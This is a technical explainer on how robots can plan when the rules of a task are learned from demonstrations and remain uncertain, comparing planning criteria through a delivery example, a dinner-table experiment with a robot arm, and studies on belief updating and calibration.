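| Overlapping | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 (δ = 0.3) |
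| Partly incompatible | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 (δ = 0.1) |

Expected satisfaction has the highest value in every row, as expected, because the table reports the quantity it maximizes. The world is simple enough that a reader can work out the behavior by hand from the definitions. The experiment does show that a learning agent finds these policies in practice. It also shows how much the belief matters, since coverage ties for the best result in three cases and is by far the worst in the fourth.

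### Setting the dinner table

The second experiment used a belief the researchers had inferred from people's demonstrations. The robot had to put eight objects in their places on a dinner table. Three of them, the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl, form a stack, so they have to go down in that order. The other five can go down at any point. Eight objects have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, and one in six of these puts the stack down in the right order, which leaves 6,720 valid orders.

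The full dataset contained 71 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues used the belief inferred from 30 of them because it left more uncertainty about the true formula than the beliefs inferred from training sets of other sizes. This belief contained 25 candidate formulas, and the true formula was the fourth most probable. In simulation, each attempt to place an object succeeded with probability 0.8.

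The researchers trained one agent with expected satisfaction, one with the most-likely criterion and two with the high-probability set. They ran each policy 20,000 times in simulation and 20 times on a UR-10 robot arm.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Automaton states | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Distinct orders in simulation | Violations in 20 physical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected satisfaction | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 | 0 |
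| High-probability set, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 | 0 |
| High-probability set, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 | 0 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 | 8 |

The most-likely policy broke the true rule in about half of its simulated runs, while the other three policies broke it in fewer than one run in a thousand. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, and it also appeared with the robot arm.

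The most likely formula lacked one of the true orderings. This could have led to so many violations if the formula fixed the place of one object in the stack but let the other two go down in either order. It would then allow 13,440 orders, half of them wrong. A policy that chose uniformly at random among these would break the true rule in about half its runs and produce about 10,400 distinct orders in 20,000 runs. Both figures are close to what the researchers recorded.

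Shah and colleagues measure how well the robot has learned the task by dividing the number of clauses a candidate shares with the true formula by the number of clauses that appear in either. Averaged over the belief, this similarity was 85%, so anyone relying on it would have had little warning of the failures. One missing clause barely lowers the score, but it spoiled every other run.

The differences among the three safer policies are much less certain. One run can satisfy all 25 candidates, so a perfectly trained agent that maximized expected satisfaction would never break the true rule. The 3 violations by the agent actually trained this way must come from imperfect value estimates and the random choices of the softmax rule, and the gap between 3 and 5 is not meaningful. The 13 violations at δ = 0.3 are harder to attribute to chance in the simulated runs. But the table has only one row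 for each setting, and a second round of training might have changed the count by as much as the differences between these policies.

### Why leaving out the true formula did little harm

The four highest probabilities in the belief on Shah and Shah's poster are 0.28, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.20. The set for δ = 0.3 needs only the first three, which add up to 0.74, and the set for δ = 0.1 needs all four, which add up to 0.94. The other 21 candidates share the remaining 0.06.

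If the true formula ranked fourth, it had a probability of 0.20, and the set for δ = 0.3 left it out. Under the robot's belief, the chance that the set left out the true formula was 0.26. The policy still complied with the true formula in all but 13 of 20,000 runs.

The likely reason is that the three formulas in the set together required the missing ordering. If none of them had required it, the robot could have ignored it, and the violation rate would have been closer to that of the most-likely policy. One of the three may have been the true formula with an extra clause, or two of them may each have contained part of the true ordering, so that the robot stacked everything correctly by satisfying both.

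This helps a robot that learns from demonstrations, because the candidates all come from the same recordings and tend to share clauses. It does not hold for every high-probability set. In the delivery example, a set that leaves out φ3 gives the robot no reason to avoid corridor c, because no other candidate bans it.

The ranking itself is in some doubt. The poster describes the true constraints as only the third most likely. If so, the set for δ = 0.3 included them, which would explain its good result. The poster also labels both the third and the fourth probability φ3, so the disagreement over the ranking may just be a numbering mistake.

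### What the robot lost by being cautious

The only drawback of caution that the experiment measured was a reduction in the number of distinct orders. Shah and colleagues call this variety "creativity" and describe a three-way trade-off between creativity, the risk of a violation and the amount of computation. They describe expected satisfaction as the most risk-averse and least creative criterion, and say that the high-probability set is more creative but violates the rule more often.

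The most-likely policy's count overstates its creativity because it includes invalid orders. The policy produced 10,215 different orders, but only 6,720 valid orders exist, so at least 3,495 of the orders it produced were wrong. If the policy chose evenly among 13,440 orders, roughly 5,200 of those it produced were valid. That is still more than any other policy produced, but the lead over the policy with δ = 0.3 is small.

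It is less clear why expected satisfaction produced only 1,962 orders. Part of the reason may be that some of the 25 candidates contain ordering constraints that nobody intended. One unnecessary constraint between two of the five objects outside the stack would halve the number of acceptable orders, to 3,360. The policy for expected satisfaction could have been following such a constraint, but the two policies based on a high-probability set could not, because each produced more than 3,360 valid orders.

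The learning method may also have reduced the variety. During evaluation the softmax temperature was 0.01, which makes the policy very sensitive to small errors in the agent's estimates. If two placements are equally good but their estimates differ by 0.02, the agent picks one about seven times as often as the other. The agent for expected satisfaction had by far the most states to learn about, so its estimates for equally good placements may have differed more. Solving the planning problem exactly, then choosing at random among equally good actions, would distinguish between the two explanations.

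Variety can be useful when something unexpected happens. When an object was hidden from view, the physical robot placed the others first and then waited for the hidden one to reappear. It was following the policy for expected satisfaction, so even the least varied of the four policies was flexible enough to handle that disturbance. Each of the three safer policies produced 20 different orders in 20 physical runs, so those runs could not show whether one was more varied than another.

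For this table, the high-probability set with δ = 0.1 seems to offer the best trade-off. Compared with expected satisfaction, it made the automaton 85% smaller and more than doubled the number of distinct orders, with no detectable increase in violations. The robot lost protection only against candidates with a combined probability of 0.06.

Shah's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* (2021), describes the resulting policies as both flexible and low in errors. Shah and colleagues are more critical in their work on interactive training, citing the risk of over-constraining the task as a reason to ask the teacher for feedback. The drop from 4,253 orders to 1,962 is consistent with that concern but doesn't prove it justified.

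Their later user study offers further evidence that planning with expected satisfaction avoids errors. Twenty-seven people each taught a robot to set a table with five objects. The robot then planned this way and set the table three times for each person without a mistake. For 11 of the 27, the most probable formula in the robot's final belief was wrong, so a robot that relied on that formula alone might have made mistakes. But the researchers didn't test such a robot, and some of the wrong formulas might not have led to mistakes.

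The study could not detect excessive caution. In one of its two tasks, the fork and knife were optional. A robot that always placed them or never placed them would have passed every test, even though either habit is stricter than the teacher wanted.

### Why the table could not separate the cautious criteria

Neither experiment included maximin, minimax regret or CVaR, and testing them in the dinner-table experiment would probably have revealed little. Bordais and Raskin prove that, if every candidate environment has nonzero probability, a policy's average probability of success is 1 exactly when its worst-case probability of success is 1. Applied to hidden formulas instead of hidden environments, this result implies that expected satisfaction and maximin favor the same policies whenever some policy is certain to satisfy every candidate. Minimax regret then favors those policies too, because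 the best achievable value for each formula is 1, so the regret for formula i is 1 − p_i.

The same holds approximately when a policy's expected satisfaction is slightly below 1. Suppose it is 0.999 and the least probable candidate has a probability of 0.05. Failures on that candidate contribute at most 0.001 to the expected failure rate, so the policy must satisfy it with probability at least 1 − 0.001/0.05 = 0.98.

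The dinner table is close to this ideal. The candidates are compatible, and the only consequence of a failed placement is another attempt, so the robot can satisfy every rule if it keeps trying. The same would be true of the delivery example if the scan and the detour took no time. Plan C would then be certain to satisfy all three candidates, and expected satisfaction, coverage, maximin and minimax regret would all select it. These criteria select different plans in the actual example only because the scan and the detour both make the robot late more often.

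The experiment therefore gives strong evidence against planning for the most likely formula when that formula has a probability of 0.28 and the others add compatible rules. It provides almost no evidence about how much delay or failure a robot should accept to guard against an improbable rule. Testing this would require a deadline, precautions that take time, and some conflicting candidate formulas. It would also require more than one task and more than one belief, because a different set of demonstrations could have made the true formula the most likely one and left all four policies with hardly any violations.

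### Nearby evidence from later work

The closest recent comparison concerns uncertain rewards rather than uncertain formulas. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns from demonstrations in a grid world and must decide whether to take a shortcut through a tile whose reward it does not know. If it plans with the average of the possible rewards, moving toward the tile has a value of 8.0 and turning away 5.2, so it takes the shortcut. If it subtracts two standard deviations from each value, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7 and the agent goes around.

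Here caution means a longer route, a trade-off that the dinner table example lacked. But this is a single illustration in which the researchers calculated what the agent would prefer. It does not show which agent would do better over many possible true rewards, and the demonstrations cannot determine the choice of a factor of two.

Another recent approach to learned rules partly avoids the choice between criteria. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) learn a task from demonstrations as a probabilistic finite automaton. They impose the safety rules throughout learning, and in their experiments the learned automaton never allowed unsafe behavior. This removes the most serious uncertainty, but only for rules that someone can state in advance, which excludes a corridor ban that the robot has to infer from demonstrations.

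Fushimi and colleagues propose letting the user decide. Their system can show the trajectory each candidate formula would produce, so the user can spot an unintended reading before the robot moves. In the delivery example, a user who saw one route through corridor c and another around it could say at once whether the corridor was off limits. The scanning rule would be easier to miss on a map, because the robot can follow the same path whether or not it scans the parcel at the depot.

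## When the belief changes or is wrong

In the delivery example so far, the robot keeps the same belief throughout every run, and every criterion treats that belief as correct. But a sign or a person's reaction can change the belief partway through a run. The belief can also be wrong, either because its probabilities are inaccurate or because the true formula is not among the candidates.

### Why acting alone teaches the robot nothing

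Under Bayes' rule, an observation changes the belief only if the candidates disagree about how likely it was.

Bordais and Raskin call a state and action "distinguishing" if the possible environments give different probabilities for what happens next. In the delivery example, no such pair exists before the run ends, so the belief stays at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), by contrast, the agent knows the formula but not the transition probabilities, and it can learn from its own moves.

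Bordais and Raskin's card game, in which the player guesses which card has two copies in a three-card deck, shows how an update works. Call the deck with two copies of card 2 "deck 2". A player who gives deck 2 a probability of 3/4 draws card 2. The new probability of deck 2 is

(3/4 × 2/3) / (3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3) = 6/7.

If the player had drawn card 1, the probability of deck 2 would have fallen to 3/5. Deck 2 remains the better guess whichever card is drawn, so one draw leaves the player's chance of winning at 3/4. Evidence is worth collecting only if some possible result would change the plan, and two draws, with the first card put back, can produce such a result. If both show card 1, the probability of deck 2 drops to 3/7 and the player switches, which raises the overall chance of winning to 7/9.

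### A sign at the corridor

Suppose a sign at the entrance to corridor c reveals whether φ3 is true. Under a new plan S, the robot scans the parcel, drives to the entrance and reads the sign. If the corridor is open, it continues as in plan B. Otherwise it turns back and takes the long way, arriving on time with probability 0.60, less than plan C's 0.70 because of the wasted trip. The satisfaction vector is (0.95, 0.95, 0.60), and the expected satisfaction is

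0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88.

Plan B scores 0.76 without the sign. Breach also falls from 0.2 to 0. Reading the sign would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the robot's on-time rate in the open corridor by less than 15 percentage points. Minimax regret also favors plan S, whose largest regret is 0.20. But maximin still selects plan C, because its lowest satisfaction probability is 0.70, compared with 0.60 for plan S.

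The sign is useful only if the robot reads it before entering the corridor. Entering the corridor makes φ3 impossible to satisfy for the rest of the run, as handing over an unscanned parcel does for φ2. A robot that expects useful evidence should postpone such steps for as long as the deadline allows. It can scan early, because scanning takes time but violates none of the candidate formulas.

The absence of a sign can also be evidence. Suppose a sign appears only if the corridor is forbidden, and someone has removed it in 10% of those cases. If the robot sees no sign, the probability of φ3 falls from 0.2 to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 0.024. It then takes the corridor, and its overall breach is 0.02.

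### Replanning and asking

Chou and colleagues build this kind of reaction into a loop. The robot plans with its current belief, starts to move, and senses whether it has met a constraint. It then discards every possible constraint that contradicts what it sensed, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and replans if the current plan now looks unsafe or inefficient. The sensing can be imprecise. For example, when their robot arm detects a contact but not its location, it records a set of points and infers that at least one of them is in collision.

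Replanning during a run can be slow, so the planner can prepare backup plans in advance. If it switches only when the current plan turns out to be unsafe, it needs backups only for the places where that plan enters possibly unsafe space. In the maze test, the quadrotor had separate backups for a partly blocked passage and a completely blocked one. Preparing backups this way assumes that the model includes every obstacle that appears.

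When no sensor can detect a rule, people have to provide the evidence. In Shah and colleagues' interactive training, the robot performs a run and the teacher accepts or rejects it. The robot chooses the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 0.5. In the delivery example, this is an unscanned delivery through corridor c, which only φ1 allows. If the teacher accepts it, φ1 must be true. If the teacher rejects it, φ2 has probability 0.6 and φ3 has 0.4. The run has an even chance of breaking the true rule, so it should be done in simulation or in a trial with an empty box.

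### Preparing a few plans in advance

Sometimes the correct formula becomes known just before the robot sets out, for example when a dispatcher confirms the day's rules. Ideally the robot would have a separate plan for every formula, but each plan may need testing, approval or staff training. Lutz and colleagues therefore compute a set of k policies, and the user picks the best one after learning which formula is correct. Their algorithm divides the possible environments into k groups and finds a policy for each group to minimize the largest regret across all environments.

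Across benchmarks that include disaster rescue and machine maintenance, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, and on two benchmarks it eliminated regret. The policies have no memory, because memory would let a single policy identify its environment and so contain several plans.

The delivery example follows the same pattern:

| Plans prepared | Best set | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
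| 1 | C | 0.30 |
| 2 | B and D | 0.05 |
| 3 | A, B and D | 0 |

Plan C is the best single compromise but is in neither of the larger sets. With B and D, the robot only needs to know whether the corridor is forbidden. Its average success rate is 0.92, the same as if it had asked that one question.

### When the true formula is missing

All the criteria assume that one of the candidates is true. Suppose instead that with probability m the true formula is not on the list. Let x be a policy's expected satisfaction under the belief, and let r be its unknown probability of satisfying the true formula if that formula is missing. If the belief is otherwise correct, the real expected satisfaction is

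(1 − m)x + mr.

Since r is between 0 and 1, the result lies between (1 − m)x and (1 − m)x + m. With m = 0.1, the range is 0.684 to 0.784 for plan B and 0.63 to 0.73 for plan C. The ranges overlap, so the missing formula could reverse the order. For example, if the missing formula requires both the scan and the detour, plan B never satisfies it and scores 0.684, while plan C scores 0.70. Omitting the formula lowers the robot's expected satisfaction by at most m, because a robot that maximizes expected satisfaction already has the best plan for the formulas on its list.

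Bayes' rule can't reveal that the correct hypothesis is missing from the list, because it always rescales the listed probabilities to add up to 1. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that such methods look for the correct hypothesis without checking whether the list contains it. In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's list of possible goals doesn't include distance from the table.

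Their robot also estimates how closely the person's actions fit its hypotheses. If the actions look almost random under every hypothesis, this "situational confidence" drops, and the robot can treat the input as something it does not understand. Shah and colleagues' likelihood provides no such signal. It gives the same tiny weight to every candidate that a demonstration violates, so if a demonstration violates all of them, the weights cancel when rescaled and the belief doesn't change. A learner should therefore check the weights before rescaling them.

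This check cannot detect every missing rule. If a teacher never enters the kitchen because it is forbidden, each demonstration still satisfies "deliver the parcel", so nothing looks unusual. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect it to be worse with a richer set of hypotheses, which can explain more of a person's behavior. Only more varied input would help detect such rules.

A wrong belief is easier to notice when an observation contradicts it. Chou and colleagues planned a robot arm's motion on the assumption that there was one box-shaped obstacle, but the arm hit a second one. No single box could explain both the demonstrations and the contact, so the planning program allowed for two boxes and recomputed its belief, and the arm reached the goal.

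*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) also gives a one-sided guarantee, without assuming that the true formula is on the list. A language model writes a pool of formulas, and a solver orders them by strictness. For each step from a stricter formula to a looser one, a separate language model call judges whether the extra cases the looser one allows still comply with the instruction. If every "yes" is right, the formulas selected for enforcement are strict enough to guarantee what the user meant, even if the pool is poor. Finding the exact meaning still requires a pool that covers it.

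In 20 cloud-security cases that experts judged, this method never selected a formula that was too loose, while a majority vote over groups of equivalent formulas did so in 25% of cases. In another 152 cases the researchers confirmed three such errors, so the "yes" judgments are not always right. A robot could use the approach for prohibitions, but a poor pool of candidate formulas might leave it with a rule so strict that the robot cannot deliver anything.

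### How much a wrong probability can cost

If the list is complete but the probabilities are wrong, the earlier limit applies: the robot loses at most twice the distance between its belief and the correct one. To see why, let b be the correct belief, b′ the robot's belief and D their total variation distance, half the sum of |b_i − b′_i|. A policy's expected satisfaction differs between the two beliefs by

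Σ (b_i − b′_i) p_i.

The positive differences b_i − b′_i add up to D and the negative ones to −D. Since each p_i is between 0 and 1, the whole sum lies between −D and D.

Suppose the robot picks the best policy for b′. Under the correct belief, that policy may score up to D less than it does under b′, and the best policy for the correct belief may score up to D more than it does under b′. The robot therefore loses at most 2D.

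The loss can come close to this limit when two rules contradict each other. If the robot gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 but the correct ones are 0.41 and 0.59, D is 0.10 and the loss is 0.18. The loss is often much smaller. If the correct belief in the delivery example were (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), D would again be 0.10, but plan B would score 0.665 against plan C's 0.70, a loss of 0.035.

### How the criteria react to three kinds of error

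The table below shows which of the original four plans each criterion selects when something is wrong with the belief:

- Overconfidence: the robot counts each piece of evidence three times, which turns a belief of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into about (0.78, 0.17, 0.05), assuming that the candidates started out equally probable.
- A stray candidate: a translator misreads the instruction and adds "deliver the parcel and never scan it", with probability 0.001.
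- A missing candidate: φ3 is true but not on the list, so φ1 has probability 0.625 and φ2 has 0.375.

| Criterion | Original belief | Overconfident | Stray candidate | φ3 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely formula | A | A | A | A |
| Expected satisfaction | B | B | B | B |
| Coverage | C | C | D | B |
| Maximin | C | C | All tie at 0 | B |
| Minimax regret | C | C | A or D | B |
| Conjunction of high-probability set, δ = 0.1 | C | B | C | B |
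| CVaR, worst 20% | C | B | C | B |
| Most completion with breach of at most 0.10 | C | B | C | B |

Overconfidence affects the criteria that use probabilities to decide how cautious to be. Plan B appears to have a breach of 0.05, which meets the limit of 0.10, but its real breach is 0.20. The most-likely criterion still chooses plan A, but the robot now underestimates its chance of having the wrong formula, at 0.22 instead of 0.5.

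The stray candidate formula does the most harm to the criteria that ignore probabilities. Plan C always scans, so it never satisfies the new formula, which plan A satisfies every time. This raises plan C's largest regret to 1, and minimax regret now ranks plans that skip the scan higher. A mistaken formula with a probability of 0.001 therefore removes the scan, which guards against a rule with a probability of 0.3. Expected satisfaction changes by at most 0.001 because it weights each formula by its probability.

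When the rule forbidding the corridor is missing from the candidate formulas, every criterion sends the robot through that corridor on every run. Under the cautious criteria, the route even appears to carry no risk of a breach. Switching to a more cautious criterion therefore does not protect against an unlisted rule.

### Why demonstrations make the belief too strict

Under Shah and colleagues' likelihood, demonstrations shift the belief toward more cautious formulas, because each one doubles the odds of any extra clause it satisfies, whether that clause is a rule or only a habit. Suppose a teacher has ten irrelevant habits, and the matching clauses are independent and start with even odds. After five demonstrations, the belief assigns 74% probability to all ten being rules, so a planner that acts on the most likely formula will obey every habit.

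A simulation by Shah and colleagues is consistent with this effect. Robots that learned only from correct demonstrations ended up about as certain as robots that also asked whether their own runs were correct, but their beliefs matched the true formula less well. The researchers suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations made an overly strict formula look probable.

Verdicts can correct this, but only if the robot tries something less strict. Suppose the teacher accepts an on-time run of plan B. That run satisfies φ1 and φ2 but not φ3, so the verdict should eliminate φ3 and leave the other two in their original ratio, with φ1 at 0.625 and φ2 at 0.375. But Shah and colleagues use the same doubling for accepted runs as for demonstrations, which raises φ2 to about 0.55. The robot chose to scan the parcel, but the update counts the scan as evidence that scanning was required. An accepted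 run without a scan would rule out φ2.

Recording errors can have the opposite effect. If a faulty sensor misses one scan during a demonstration, the demonstration appears to violate φ2, and the probability of φ2 falls to nearly zero. Fahim and colleagues' method could avoid this by also considering the corrected trace, which differs from the recording in a single entry.

### Checking the probabilities

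A belief is calibrated if formulas it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time. Testing this requires instructions whose correct formulas are known. The tester groups predictions with similar probabilities and compares each group's average probability with the share that were correct. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if not.

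Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested language models on ordinary questions rather than formulas. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used each group's share as its probability. A translator could build a belief in the same way by grouping equivalent formulas. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step.

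Agreement among samples can be misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were multiple choice, so the error rate is weak evidence about current translators. But some GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, which suggests that a second model is not a fully independent check.

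Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* that a score can separate right from wrong translations into formal specifications well and still be a poor probability. On one set of logic problems, a measure of how much a model's programs varied in structure ranked a wrong result as more uncertain than a right one about 93% of the time, but its calibration error was 0.44. Such a score could help a robot decide when to ask a person, but using it as b_i in an expected-satisfaction calculation would be a mistake.

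Many calibration tests also cover only the most probable answer. In the delivery example, the choice between plans B and C depends on φ3, the least probable candidate, so the tester would also need to check the probabilities of individual rules. Small probabilities are hard to check. Suppose a tester collects 200 rules, each with a stated probability of 1%. If the real rate is 2%, there is still about a 24% chance that two or fewer are correct, which would make the stated figure look accurate or too high.
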